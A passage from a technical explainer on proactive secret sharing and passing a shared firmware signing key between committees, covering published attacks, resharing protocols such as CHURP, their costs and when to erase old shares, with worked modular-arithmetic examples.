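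Nikov and Nikova (2005), in *On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes*, asked what happens if a holder compromised during a refresh counts towards the limit in only one period, instead of in both periods as in the 1995 model. The known zero then helps the attacker, because it leaves the sum of all the contributions with only t−1 unknown coefficients. An attacker who sees the sum's values at t−1 positions can calculate the values at all the others.

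Suppose a thief stole holder 1's share, 8, and then lost access to holder 1's machine. During the refresh, the thief has access to holder 3's machine and sees the values 12, 10 and 6, which add up to 11 modulo 17. The only line that is 0 at X = 0 and 11 at X = 3 is 15X, which is 15 at X = 1. The thief adds 15 to the stolen 8 and gets holder 1's new share, 6. The thief can then compute the key from this share and holder 3's new share, 8.

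Under the 1995 rules the attack doesn't count as a break, because a 2-of-3 committee tolerates only one compromise per period and this thief made two in the old period. Holder 3 also still has its old share during the refresh, so the thief could have combined 8 with 14 and ignored the new values. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) acknowledges this problem with the looser count. The attack is best taken as a reason to check every machine just before a refresh.

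The other attacks broke schemes even under the stricter 1995 rules. These schemes were meant to withstand attackers with unlimited computing power, so they couldn't use Feldman's commitments and rely on polynomials in two variables instead. The dealer picks a symmetric polynomial, meaning F(X, Y) = F(Y, X), and gives holder i the one-variable polynomial F(X, i), whose value at X = 0 is the ordinary share. Holders 1 and 2 can check the dealer by comparing F(2, 1) with F(1, 2), which should be equal.

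In a refresh, each holder contributes a random symmetric polynomial D(X, Y) that is zero when X and Y are both zero. Douglas Stinson and Ruizhong Wei, who designed the first scheme of this kind, had the holders prove that D meets this condition by publishing D(X, 0). But because D is symmetric, D(i, 0) equals D(0, i), which is what holder i adds to its ordinary share. A thief could use the public messages to update any stolen share, so the refresh protected nothing. In the running example, publishing D(X, 0) would be like announcing the total, 15X, to everyone. Feldman's commitments reveal only 64¹⁵, and when the numbers are large, a thief with the 8 can't use that to compute the 6.

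D'Arco and Stinson found this flaw in 2002 and proposed two repairs, both of which failed. One used asymmetric polynomials and gave each holder two one-variable polynomials instead of one. Nikov and Nikova showed that the published proof still revealed the change to one of the two polynomials, which was enough to reconstruct the secret.

The other repair added Y·D(X, Y) to the old polynomial. This term is always zero when Y is zero, so nobody has to prove that it is. But the result is no longer symmetric, and the holders could compare values only by keeping a running total of all past changes. As Nikov and colleagues explain, an intruder who finds this total next to the current share can multiply the total by the holder's number and subtract the product from the share to recover the holder's original share. An intruder who breaks into t holders over any number of years therefore gets t matching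 shares, as if the committee had never refreshed.

Nikov and colleagues repaired the scheme by adding (X + Y)·D(X, Y) instead. This is also zero when both variables are zero, but it stays symmetric, so the holders need no running total. The repaired scheme tolerates only t−2 compromised holders, down from t−1, because t−1 of them together could work out D. It also needs a larger committee, with at least eleven members to withstand three hostile holders, compared with seven in the 1995 protocol.

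A committee that shares a signing key has no reason to use these schemes, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could derive the key from the public key anyway. But their failures would have been hard to notice in use, because after every refresh the shares had changed, the secret was still the same, and any quorum could recover it. A committee that checked only these three things in its own software would not detect a refresh that gave no protection, so it also needs a security proof for the protocol and outside experts who try to break the program.

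## Passing the key to a new committee with a new threshold

Over a chip's working life, some holders will resign or lose the others' trust, and states may join or leave an agreement. With the tools described so far, the others can replace one holder by restoring the departing holder's share on a successor's machine and then refreshing without the person who left. This is clumsy when several members change at once, and it can't lower the threshold. Rebuilding the key on one machine and splitting it again would allow any change, but whoever controlled that machine would get the whole key.

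In the early 1990s, Gus Simmons posed the problem of passing on a shared secret without rebuilding it, as Desmedt (2016) recalls in *Optimal round VSS with a non-interactive Dealer*. An early solution made the shares grow with every handover. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, avoided this growth for keys like the one in the running example. They had two situations in mind. In one, an enemy has permanently taken over two holders and is close to taking over two more, so the rest want a higher threshold. In the other, an organisation that decides by majority, such as the United Nations, gains members and needs to raise its threshold to match.

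### Splitting each share among the new holders

Each member of an old quorum treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new holders. If the new threshold is t′, old holder i picks a random polynomial gᵢ of degree t′−1 whose constant term is its share sᵢ. It privately sends new holder j the sub-share gᵢ(j). New holder j multiplies each sub-share by the sender's weight λᵢ, the same weight the old quorum would use to recover the key, and adds the results:

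s′ⱼ = Σ λᵢ·gᵢ(j),

where the sum runs over the old quorum. The old holders then erase their shares and the sub-shares they sent.

After the refresh in the last example, the three shares were 6, 7 and 8, with all values modulo 17. Suppose old holders 1 and 3, who have shares 6 and 8 and weights 10 and 8, pass the key from the 2-of-3 committee to a 3-of-5 committee. Because the new threshold is 3, each needs a parabola. Holder 1 picks 6 + 2X + 4X², and holder 3 picks 8 + 11X + 3X².

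| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 | New holder 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-share from old holder 1 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Sub-share from old holder 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| New share | 7 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 3 |

New holder 1, for instance, computes 10·12 + 8·5 = 160, which leaves remainder 7.

Since all the new holders use the same weights, their shares are values of a single polynomial, F(X) = Σ λᵢ·gᵢ(X). Its degree is t′−1, and its value at X = 0 is Σ λᵢ·sᵢ, which is the key. In the example, ten times the first parabola plus eight times the second is 124 + 108X + 64X², or 5 + 6X + 13X² modulo 17. New holders 1, 2 and 3 have shares 7, 1 and 4 and weights 3, −3 and 1, so they recover 3·7 − 3·1 + 4 = 22, which is again the key 5 modulo 17. The public key is still 64⁵ = 93.

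Nobody assembles the key during the transfer, because the new holders compute the weighted sum only at positions 1 to 5, not at 0. They don't learn the old shares either, unless three of them pool what one old holder sent. From 12, 9 and 14 they would get 3·12 − 3·9 + 14 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17, old holder 1's share. Two new holders would learn nothing about that share, and three can compute the key anyway. Old holder 1 knows the first row of the table but not the second, so it can't work out anyone's new share.

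Wong, Wang and Wing (2002), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, proved that a thief who steals t−1 old shares and t′−1 new ones can't determine the key. Suppose the thief has the old share 6 and the new shares 7 and 1. For each of the 17 possible keys, exactly one line passes through that key and the 6, and exactly one parabola passes through that key, the 7 and the 1, so all 17 keys remain equally likely.

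### Agreeing on the old contributors

The weights depend on which old holders contribute, so the new holders must all use the same set. Any two of the three old holders are enough. Suppose old holder 2 also splits its share, 7, with the parabola 7 + 3X + X². Old holders 1 and 2 have the weights 2 and −1, and their contributions combine to give the parabola 5 + X + 7X², which works as well as the earlier one.

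If the message from old holder 3 to new holder 3 is lost, the new committee can end up with the wrong key. New holder 3 then uses the contributions of old holders 1 and 2 and gets 2·14 − 8 = 20, or 3, while new holders 1 and 2 use those of old holders 1 and 3 and get 7 and 1 as before. Their shares combine to 3·7 − 3·1 + 3 = 21, which makes the key 4 instead of 5, even though nobody cheated and each sub-share that arrived was correct. The new committee might not notice until its first signature failed, after the old holders had erased their shares.

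Schultz (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, criticised Desmedt and Jajodia for not specifying whose sub-shares to accept when some old holders are faulty and some messages never arrive. Schultz's protocol is for asynchronous networks, where messages may take any length of time to arrive. In it, the machines vote on a set of contributions before anyone computes a new share.

*Pivot* avoids the question by naming the old quorum in advance. Each member multiplies its share by its weight before splitting it, so the new holders only have to add. In the example, old holder 1 would split 10·6 = 60, which is 9 modulo 17, and old holder 3 would split 8·8 = 64, which is 13. The sum is 22, which is again 5. However, if one member of the named quorum drops out, the others' contributions are useless and they have to start again. In Desmedt and Jajodia's version, all the old holders can send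 sub-shares and the new committee can pick any complete quorum afterwards. Nine holders who meet in person can make this choice by signing a list of contributors before they compute anything.

### Consistent sub-shares of the wrong number

An old holder can also cheat. Desmedt and Jajodia expected commitments like Feldman's to extend easily to their protocol, but Wong and colleagues showed that a straightforward extension misses one kind of fraud.

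Suppose old holder 3 pretends that its share is 9 instead of 8 and uses the parabola 9 + 11X + 3X². It publishes the matching commitments, 64⁹ = 8, 64¹¹ = 14 and 64³ = 9. New holder 1 receives the sub-share 6 and finds that 64⁶ and 8·14·9 are both 81 modulo 103. The other four checks also succeed, because the sub-shares lie on one parabola. But the new shares are 15, 9, 12, 7 and 11, and the key they share is 13. Its public key is 76 instead of 93, so the chips would reject signatures made with it.

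Members can use commitments to detect a contribution with the wrong constant term during a refresh, because that term must be zero. The constant term in a handover is a secret share, so a newcomer has no obvious value to compare it with.

Wong and colleagues state two conditions, which first appeared in Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*:

- SUBSHARES-VALID: for each old holder i in the quorum, any t′ of its sub-shares recombine to the same number, sᵢ.
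- SHARES-VALID: the numbers sᵢ recombine to the key, so Σ λᵢ·sᵢ = s.

If both hold, every new quorum has correct shares of the original key. Feldman's check covers only SUBSHARES-VALID. To check SHARES-VALID without seeing any share, the new holders take each old holder's commitment to its constant term, Sᵢ = g^(sᵢ), and test whether

∏ Sᵢ^(λᵢ) = gˢ,

where ∏ means the product over the old quorum and gˢ is the public key.

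The honest commitments to 6 and 8 are 81 and 13, and 81¹⁰·13⁸ is 93 modulo 103, as it should be. If the false commitment 8 replaces 13, the product 81¹⁰·8⁸ is 76, and the new holders reject the handover. Old holder 3 could instead publish the correct commitment, 13, while still sending sub-shares of 9. The product would then be right, but new holder 1 would catch the fraud because 64⁶ is 81 and 13·14·9 is 93.

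The product confirms only the total. Two conspirators could replace 6 and 8 with 7 and 11, since 10·7 + 8·11 = 158 also leaves remainder 5. This is harmless because the new shares still give the right key.

For this check, the new holders need to know the true public key. In Wong and colleagues' archive system, only the old holders could tell them, and a majority of the chosen quorum might lie. A firmware key doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check the public key against the hash in the fuses.

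### Finding the cheat

A wrong product shows that somebody in the old quorum lied, but not who. The protocol then starts again with a different quorum, and continues until one passes. If t−1 old holders are hostile, the number of failed attempts can reach

C(n, t) − C(n−t+1, t),

which is the number of quorums with at least one hostile member. For a 5-of-9 committee, this is 126 − 1 = 125. Computers that are always online might get through 125 attempts, but people who bring their shares out of a safe once a quarter could not. Schultz also objected that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the committee.

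A longer version of the paper, *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes*, mentions an alternative in which the old holders keep commitments to everyone's shares and pass on the whole list. New holders with an authentic list would see immediately that old holder 3 published 8 where the list has 13. For efficiency, the paper's preferred method passes on only the commitment to the key. With nine holders, though, the list takes only about 300 bytes, so it is worth sending to avoid 125 restarts.

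Desmedt and Jajodia had treated these commitments as public in their sketch, so the fraud works only if newcomers must rely on each old holder to report its own commitment. Wong and colleagues found the same gap in a scheme for RSA keys by Yair Frankel and others. Holders who stayed on could check a commitment against their records from the previous round, but new members had none.

Anyone can compute commitments to the new polynomial's coefficients from the commitments the old holders published. The new holders never learn these coefficients, which is why Wong and Wing thought the commitments would be unavailable after the first handover. Old holders 1 and 3 committed to their X coefficients, 2 and 11, with 79 and 14, and 79¹⁰·14⁸ is 81, the commitment to the new coefficient 6. In the same way, the commitment to 13 is 76. The public record for the new committee is therefore 93, 81 and 76,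 which gives a commitment to each new share for use in the next handover. For new holder 2, whose share is 1, the commitment is 93·81²·76⁴ = 64, which equals 64¹ as required.

Recent designs still have to deal with both kinds of fraud. *Giskard* (2026), a protocol for combining the results of many machines that train a model together, passes shared sums from one committee to another. It uses error-correcting codes to guard against both inconsistent sub-shares and consistent sub-shares of a wrong number. These codes limit its thresholds to about a quarter of the committee.

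### New holders who cheat

In the protocol of Wong and colleagues, every new holder announces whether its checks succeeded, and the handover stops if any of them reports a failure. Wong and colleagues assume that all the new holders are honest, arguing that the protocol is meant to detect cheating by the old ones. They add that Feldman's scheme also relies on recipients to keep correct shares and reject wrong ones.

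Desmedt objected to this assumption, and Schultz called it unrealistic, because the new holders' machines are on a network and an attacker can break into them even during the handover. A single hostile new holder could block every handover by falsely reporting a failure. In a committee of governments, any state due to receive a share could block the admission or expulsion of any other.

*An extended verifiable secret redistribution protocol for archival systems* (Gupta and Gopinath, 2006) requires only a majority of the new holders to be trustworthy. The accusation procedure from the 1995 refresh protocol should also work here if the old holders encrypt and broadcast all their sub-shares.

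Desmedt and Kirill Morozov designed a protocol that tolerates cheaters in both committees and needs no commitments, so it withstands attackers with unlimited computing power. The new holders check the old shares with a sum that is zero when the shares are correct. For three shares on a line, this sum is the first minus twice the second plus the third, as in 6 − 2·7 + 8 = 0. Each new holder computes the same sum from its three sub-shares and broadcasts the result. With the parabolas used above, new holders 1, 2 and 3 get 12, 0 and 15. These results are shares of the old shares' sum, and recombining them gives 3·12 − 3·0 + 15 = 51, which is 0 modulo 17. If old holder 3 had split 9 instead of 8, recombining would have given 1.

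The protocol can identify cheaters and correct their errors only if fewer than a third of each committee is dishonest, and it ties the threshold to that limit. With nine holders, the threshold can be at most three, which is too low for states that want a majority to approve each release. The new holders also have to try every possible group of cheaters until one explains the errors. This is feasible for nine holders, but Desmedt lists an efficient method for larger committees as an open problem. For a signing key, whose security already depends on limits to the attacker's computing power, commitments are simpler and allow any threshold.

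### Adding, removing and replacing holders

Every change of membership or threshold uses the same operation. Only the recipients of the sub-shares and the degree of the old holders' polynomials differ. The table starts from a 5-of-9 committee.

| Change | New committee | What the old quorum does |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | 5-of-9 | Sends sub-shares to the same nine holders |
| Add a holder | 5-of-10 | Sends sub-shares to the newcomer as well |
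| Remove a holder | 5-of-8 | Sends nothing to the departing holder |
| Replace a holder | 5-of-9 | Sends sub-shares to the successor instead |
| Raise the threshold | 6-of-9 | Uses polynomials of degree 5 instead of 4 |
| Lower the threshold | 4-of-9 | Uses polynomials of degree 3 instead of 4 |

One handover can combine several of these changes with little communication. For example, when five old holders pass the key to nine new ones without changing the threshold, they publish 25 commitments and send 45 sub-shares.

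Removing a member requires new shares for all the remaining holders. If they only deleted the expelled member from a list, that member's share would still work with theirs, and a thief could use it as one of the five. Adding a member is easier because the others can keep their shares and compute the newcomer's with the method for restoring a lost one. On the line 5 + X, a fourth holder would get 9. Unlike a full handover, though, adding a member this way doesn't make previously stolen shares worthless.

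Departing holders don't have to cooperate, because any quorum can pass on the key. Five members of a 5-of-9 committee could expel the other four or give the key to strangers. No protocol can stop them, since five shares are enough to compute the key. The threshold for signing firmware is therefore also the threshold for deciding who controls the key in future.

### Lowering the threshold

After a handover from 5-of-9 to 3-of-5, anyone who gets three of the new shares can reconstruct the key. If the committee later returns to 5-of-9, copies of those three shares can still be used to reconstruct the same key, and the chips will still accept its signatures.

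Even a short period at a lower threshold can account for most of the total risk. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1% per holder per quarter, the chance of losing three of five holders in the same quarter is about 1 in 100,000, which is about 20 times the risk for a 5-of-9 committee with quarterly refresh over a decade.

Schultz describes a way to lower the threshold by one that takes little work: the holders add an imaginary member to the committee and give its share to everyone. In the 3-of-5 example, the parabola's value at X = 6 is 16, and any two holders can combine this number with their own shares to compute the key. New holders 1 and 2 would use the weights −1, 7 and 12 and get −7 + 7·1 + 12·16 = 192, which is 5 modulo 17. At the next handover, the committee can leave out the imaginary member and restore the old threshold, but this doesn't help against a thief who copied two shares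 while the extra one was known. Schultz intended the method for administrators who raise the threshold while a computer worm is spreading and lower it once they have installed the fix.

Software shouldn't lower the threshold by itself. In the archive prototype of Wong and colleagues, the servers redistribute the shares whenever they detect a server joining or leaving, and set the new threshold at a bare majority. An attacker who knocked four of nine servers offline could turn a 5-of-9 committee into a 3-of-5 committee without breaking into any of them. For a firmware key, people should approve each change of threshold, and a temporary absence should not trigger one.

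### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold need not require more old contributors than any other handover. In the example, two old holders created a 3-of-5 committee by using parabolas instead of lines. In Schultz's protocol, however, new holders reconstruct their shares from masked values, much as in the restoration of a lost share, so they need as many correct senders as the new threshold. One handover can therefore roughly double the threshold at most. Raising it further requires first passing the key through a temporary, larger committee.

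Under any protocol, the higher threshold protects the key only if enough old holders erase their shares. After the move to 3-of-5, old holders 1 and 3 can still recover the key by computing 10·6 + 8·8 if they kept their shares. Desmedt and Jajodia showed that it is enough for n−t+1 old holders to erase theirs, because the remaining t−1 can't form a quorum. This is two holders in a 2-of-3 committee and five in a 5-of-9 committee.

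New members can't verify that the founders have erased their old shares. Suppose five states hold a key with a threshold of three, and four more join on condition that the threshold rises to five. Unless at least three founders have erased their old shares, three of them could still sign firmware without the newcomers, and the chips would accept it. Since states can't replace a fused key, founders who expect to expand would do better to set a high threshold from the start. They could choose 5-of-5, where losing a single share would end all signing, or 4-of-5, which would tolerate one loss.

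## Cheaper handovers between large committees

When five members of a 5-of-9 committee pass their key to nine new holders, the handover takes a few kilobytes of data. For a committee of a thousand, which blockchain operators might form, it would take gigabytes. Newer protocols need far less, but they make different assumptions about the network, the setup and the number of hostile holders.

### Why the cost grows so quickly

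Suppose t old holders pass a key to n new ones without changing the threshold. Each old holder sends a sub-share to every new holder, for a total of t·n sub-shares. Each old holder also publishes t commitments, one for each coefficient of its polynomial. Every new holder needs all t² commitments for its checks, for a total of t²·n deliveries. With a bare-majority threshold, t is about half of n, so doubling the committee multiplies the sub-shares by four and the delivered commitments by eight. The table assumes 32 bytes for each number.

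| Committee | Sub-shares | Commitments delivered | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 45 | 225 | 9 KB |
| 51-of-101 | 5,151 | 262,701 | 8.6 MB |
| 501-of-1,001 | 501,501 | 251 million | 8.1 GB |

The new holders must also make sure that they all received the same commitments. A blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly, solves this because everyone reads the same entries. But *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) puts the price of writing data promptly to the Ethereum blockchain at hundreds of dollars per megabyte, and therefore counts that data separately from private messages.

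Protecting against misbehaviour can require sending even more data. In Schultz's protocol, each old holder sends the others a proposal whose size grows with n², so the total traffic grows with n⁴. Maram and colleagues calculated 5.3 GB of traffic for 100 holders, even when nobody misbehaves.

### Sharing with a polynomial in two variables

CHURP, the protocol that Maram and colleagues designed, hides the key in a polynomial with two variables, B(x, y), whose value at (0, 0) is the key. Its degree is t−1 in x and 2t−2 in y. For a 2-of-3 committee with the key 5, it could be

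B(x, y) = 5 + x + (2 + 3x)y + (1 + 4x)y².

The table gives its values modulo 17.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| x = 1 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 15 |
| x = 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| x = 3 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 5 |

Between handovers, holders 1, 2 and 3 have the rows x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 respectively. The first entries of these rows, 6, 7 and 8, are ordinary shares on the line 5 + X. The holders sign with these shares as before, and any two rows are enough to compute the key.

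Recovering the key from columns takes three of them. The entries 8, 13 and 3 at the top of columns 1 to 3 lie on the parabola 5 + 2Y + Y², and two points on a parabola don't determine its value at zero. In general, t rows or 2t−1 columns give the key.

During a handover, CHURP passes on the existing polynomial before randomising it, so both committees briefly hold pieces of the same polynomial. An attacker may control t−1 members of each committee, or 2t−2 in total, and could compute the key if all of them had ordinary shares of that polynomial. To protect the key, CHURP gives the new holders only columns until the randomising is complete.

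Suppose the attacker has row 1 from an old holder, column 2 from the previous handover and column 3 from a new holder. Adding any nonzero constant multiple of (x−1)(y−2)(y−3) to B changes B(0, 0) but leaves that row and those columns the same, so all 17 keys remain possible. This also defeats Nikov and Nikova's attack on the 1995 refresh, in which an attacker used the known zero to update a stolen share.

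### The three steps of a handover

Suppose holder 3 leaves and a newcomer takes position 3, while holders 1 and 2 stay. In the first step, each old holder sends each new holder the entry where its row crosses the new holder's column. The newcomer receives 15 from holder 1 and 10 from holder 2. The line through these points is 3 + 12x, which is column 3.

In the second step, the new holders randomise the polynomial. In earlier schemes, every holder made a complete two-variable polynomial and sent a piece of it to everyone else, so the data grew with n³. In CHURP, 2t−1 of the new holders first run a refresh like the one from 1995, using polynomials of degree 2t−2 that are zero at Y = 0. If these add up to Y + 3Y², the three holders get 4, 14 and 13. Each holder then picks a random line with that value as its constant term, such as 4 + 2x, 14 + 5x and 13 + 10x, and adds it to its column. The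 columns become 12 + 10x, 10 + 11x and 16 + 5x. Their constant terms still give the key, because 3·12 − 3·10 + 16 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

In the third step, the new holders exchange entries again to turn columns back into rows. The newcomer receives 8 and 9, computes 14 from its own column, and combines the three into its signing share, 3·8 − 3·9 + 14 = 11. The other two signing shares are 7 and 9. All three shares lie on the line 5 + 2X, and the public key is still 93. The old holders then delete their rows, and the new holders delete their columns.

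### Smaller commitments and their trusted setup

Much of the saving comes from KZG, a commitment scheme by Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg. Feldman's scheme needs a commitment for every coefficient, but a single KZG commitment covers a whole polynomial and takes 65 bytes in CHURP, whatever the degree.

KZG begins with a setup that picks a secret number τ, publishes g raised to τ, τ², τ³ and so on, and destroys τ. A sender can use the published numbers to compute g raised to φ(τ), which is the commitment to the polynomial φ. To prove that φ(i) = v, the sender divides φ(X) − v by X − i. The division leaves no remainder only if v is correct. For example, the column 16 + 5x has the value 4 at 1, modulo 17. Subtracting 4 gives 12 + 5X, which equals 5(X − 1) modulo 17. A false value of 6 would leave the remainder 15. The sender publishes g raised to the quotient's value at τ as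 the proof, which the recipient can check without learning the rest of the polynomial.

Anyone who kept τ could prove false values. Several people can run the setup together, which makes it safe if at least one of them is honest, but outsiders can't confirm that any of them was. Maram and colleagues therefore added a check that works even if the setup was compromised. The new holders publish commitments to their signing shares, and everyone compares the weighted product of these commitments with the public key, as Wong and colleagues did with the old shares. A second test confirms that the polynomial has the right degree.

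### When someone misbehaves

The default version of CHURP finishes only if every participant follows the rules. If one doesn't, this version detects the fault but can't identify who caused it, so the committee switches to a slower version.

In the first fallback, holders encrypt their messages, attach proofs that the contents are correct, and post everything on the blockchain, so everyone can see who cheated. The committee expels the cheating member, and the old holders publish the entries they had sent to that member so that the others can continue without its column. This works if fewer than half of each committee's members are hostile, but the data on the blockchain grows with n² instead of n.

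The second fallback is for a failure of KZG itself. It uses Pedersen commitments and error-correcting codes, and works only if fewer than a third of the holders are hostile. With nine holders, it can tolerate two hostile ones instead of four.

CHURP can also change the threshold. To raise it, the new holders randomise with a polynomial of higher degree. To lower it, they add imaginary members and publish those members' shares, much as in Schultz's method. They need two imaginary members each time the threshold drops by one, because the polynomial has a higher degree in y.

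### What CHURP costs

When nobody misbehaves, the data written to the blockchain grows with n and the private messages with n². For 101 holders, Maram and colleagues reported about 3 KB on the blockchain and 2.3 MB in private messages, roughly 2,300 times less than Schultz's protocol requires.

CHURP exchanges less data than plain resharing when a committee has more than about 25 holders. By the formula of Maram and colleagues, 1,001 holders would exchange about 227 MB with CHURP, compared with the 8.1 GB for plain resharing in the first table. Nine holders would exchange 21 KB with CHURP, more than the 9 KB for plain resharing, because CHURP sends a proof with every value.

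In the 2019 tests, a handover between about 100 rented servers took 2.9 seconds when they were all in one region and 4.5 seconds when they were spread across North America, Asia and Europe. With 1,001 servers in one region, it took about three minutes. These times exclude the wait for the blockchain, which was then about 15 seconds per write on Ethereum, because the tests used a trusted machine in its place. Maram and colleagues tested only the default version, so they did not measure how long a handover takes when someone cheats.

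### Adding committee changes to Schnorr signing

FROST, by Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg, is a threshold Schnorr signature protocol that needs two rounds of messages per signature. Its committee and threshold are fixed. *Dynamic-FROST*, by Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues, combines FROST with CHURP so that the committee and threshold can change while the public key stays the same.

CHURP uses a polynomial in two variables, but FROST's shares come from a polynomial in one, so the holders first convert them. Each holder picks a random polynomial whose constant term is its share, and together these polynomials define one in two variables. After this one-time conversion, the holders run CHURP at the end of each period and sign with FROST in between. Cimatti and colleagues proved that the combination is secure against forgery, even if the attacker can obtain signatures on other messages of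 its choice. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the holders are hostile and that messages arrive within a known time during handovers.

Cimatti and colleagues chose CHURP over protocols for asynchronous networks partly because they believed those protocols require a dealer. That objection is weak for resharing, because each old holder deals out only its own share and nobody needs to know the key. A small committee may not need CHURP, because FROST's shares are ordinary Shamir shares and plain resharing works on them directly.

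### Handovers without a time limit

CHURP treats a late message as a fault and switches to its resource-intensive fallback. In an asynchronous network, where delays have no limit, this could happen in every handover. Protocols for such networks don't rely on deadlines, but they can't guarantee completion if a third or more of the holders are hostile, so a committee of nine can tolerate at most two hostile holders.

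The usual baseline has been the protocol in *Long Live The Honey Badger* (Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, 2023). It starts from plain resharing. Each old holder encrypts its sub-shares and broadcasts them with proofs that they match its commitments. Everyone can check all the proofs, so if one honest new holder accepts a contribution, the other honest ones eventually do too. The new holders then vote on which t contributions to use, and each supports a proposal only after receiving every contribution in it.

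The protocol's overhead is on the order of n³, even when some holders are hostile. In earlier protocols, a single slow machine could multiply the overhead by n. This protocol also allows thresholds well above a third and needs no trusted setup for its commitments. A 5-of-9 committee could withstand two holders who break the rules and two more who only leak their shares.

Yurek and colleagues describe a more efficient method for committees with many keys. Both committees receive shares of the same random number, which nobody knows. The old committee adds this number to the key and reveals only the sum, and each new holder subtracts its share of the random number from it. For example, if the key is 5 and the random number is 9, the old committee reveals 14. If the new holders' shares of 9 are 15, 4 and 10, subtracting each from 14 modulo 17 gives 16, 10 and 4, which are shares of 5.

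On one laptop core, a member of a ten-holder committee needed 24 seconds of computation to receive and pass on 1,000 keys at a threshold of about a third. The version for higher thresholds took more than two hours, or nearly 8 seconds per key, and about 15 seconds per key with 19 holders. Most of that time went into the encryption and its proofs.

### Faster protocols since 2025

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing*, reduced the number of messages to order n² in all cases. The amount of data is also of order n² if everyone is honest and the network is fast, but n³ in the worst case. For committees of 4 to 400, they estimated 19 to 100 times less data than Yurek and colleagues' protocol in the good case and 8 to 14 times less in the worst. In tests on Amazon's servers, handovers took 1.9 seconds with 4 holders and 8 seconds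 with 64. The main version needs a trusted setup, but the paper gives two less efficient ways to avoid it.

*GoSSamer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the computationally heavy commitments. It checks shares using only hashes and symmetric encryption, which are fast and resist quantum computers, and it needs no trusted setup. The holders confirm that both committees received the same random numbers by combining the numbers with unpredictable weights and comparing the results, which would almost certainly differ if the numbers did.

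With ten holders in each committee, GoSSamer reshared 10,000 keys in 8.8 seconds, compared with 115 seconds for Yurek and colleagues' protocol. But each run has a fixed communication overhead of order n³ log n, so GoSSamer saves the most data when a committee has thousands of keys. Both protocols assume that fewer than a third of the holders are hostile and that the attacker chooses them before the period begins, whereas a real thief might choose the next target after watching the handover.

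That test used a threshold of 4-of-10, lower than most signing committees would want. Xing and colleagues also tested an extension for thresholds of about two thirds. With 16 holders, it reshared 300 keys in 13 seconds, while the older protocol took 21 minutes. The extension attaches a public value, g raised to the share, so it no longer relies only on hashes and symmetric encryption.

In *Computationally and Communication Efficient Batched Asynchronous DPSS from Lightweight Cryptography*, Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues (2025) also built a protocol from hashes and symmetric encryption. It tolerates as many hostile holders as an asynchronous network allows, and it reshared 100,000 secrets between committees of 112 in under a minute. They reported delays 22 times shorter than in the best earlier work.

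Some fast protocols for changing committees would be useless for a fused key. *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Reconfiguration and Its Applications*, by Feng, Gao and colleagues, reports a time of about a minute with 256 servers around the world, but its main protocol gives the new committee a new key. Only an extension for secret sharing preserves the old one. The saving comes from checking about 30 randomly chosen contributions instead of all of them, so a committee of twenty would not benefit.

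Speed comparisons between these protocols are rough, because the tests used different machines, thresholds and numbers of keys. Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing* by implementing seven protocols for the sharing step in a common framework. They found that message count was a poor guide to speed, and that recovery from faults could take up most of the running time in protocols designed for cases where nothing goes wrong.

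### A committee of five to twenty institutions

For a firmware key with five to twenty holders, none of this overhead matters much. An 11-of-20 committee that reshares in the plain way sends 84 KB. If the old holders encrypt every sub-share and broadcast it to everyone, so that the committee can settle accusations, the total is about half a megabyte. Each new holder checks eleven sub-shares, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Even Schultz's protocol would need less than 9 MB, by the formula of Maram and colleagues.

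Such a committee can therefore choose the protocol that is easiest to check and requires the least of its members. Plain resharing with a full list of commitments does well on both. It needs no trusted setup, so rival states don't have to run one together and then trust the result. It also needs only five old holders to pass on a 5-of-9 key. CHURP's default version would require all nine members of a new 5-of-9 committee to take part in the randomising, and one absence would trigger the fallback.

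Asynchronous protocols offer little to holders who meet in person, since they can see who is absent and wait for a late colleague. Remote holders could set a deadline of several days, so late messages would be unlikely. For nine governments, an asynchronous protocol's lower tolerance for hostile members would be a greater drawback than its computing time. It can withstand at most two hostile members, whereas plain resharing with a 5-of-9 threshold can withstand four if messages arrive by the deadlines.

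The faster protocols would be useful if the institutions held a separate key for every chip. At the best rates Xing and colleagues measured for ten holders, resharing a million keys would take a little over eight minutes with GoSSamer and more than three hours with the 2023 protocol. But a manufacturer that uses one verification key for a whole product line needs only one handover.

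## Switching from old shares to new without losing the key

Every refresh or handover ends when the holders erase their old shares, and choosing when to do so is the riskiest part of the procedure. If they erase them before enough new shares work, nobody can ever sign with the key again, and chips with the matching verification key in their fuses could never receive another firmware update, even to fix a flaw. If the holders wait too long, a thief has more time to collect a quorum of the old shares, which still work.

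Erasing old shares too late is much less dangerous than erasing them too early. For the earlier 5-of-9 committee with quarterly refreshes, the risk of theft within ten years was about 5 in 10 million. If the holders always kept their old shares for an extra week, the risk would rise to about 7 in 10 million, and for an extra quarter, to about 150 in 10 million. Erasing old shares too early even once can destroy the key. Holders who are unsure whether a refresh succeeded should therefore keep both their old and new shares until they know.

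### The forget-and-forgive attack

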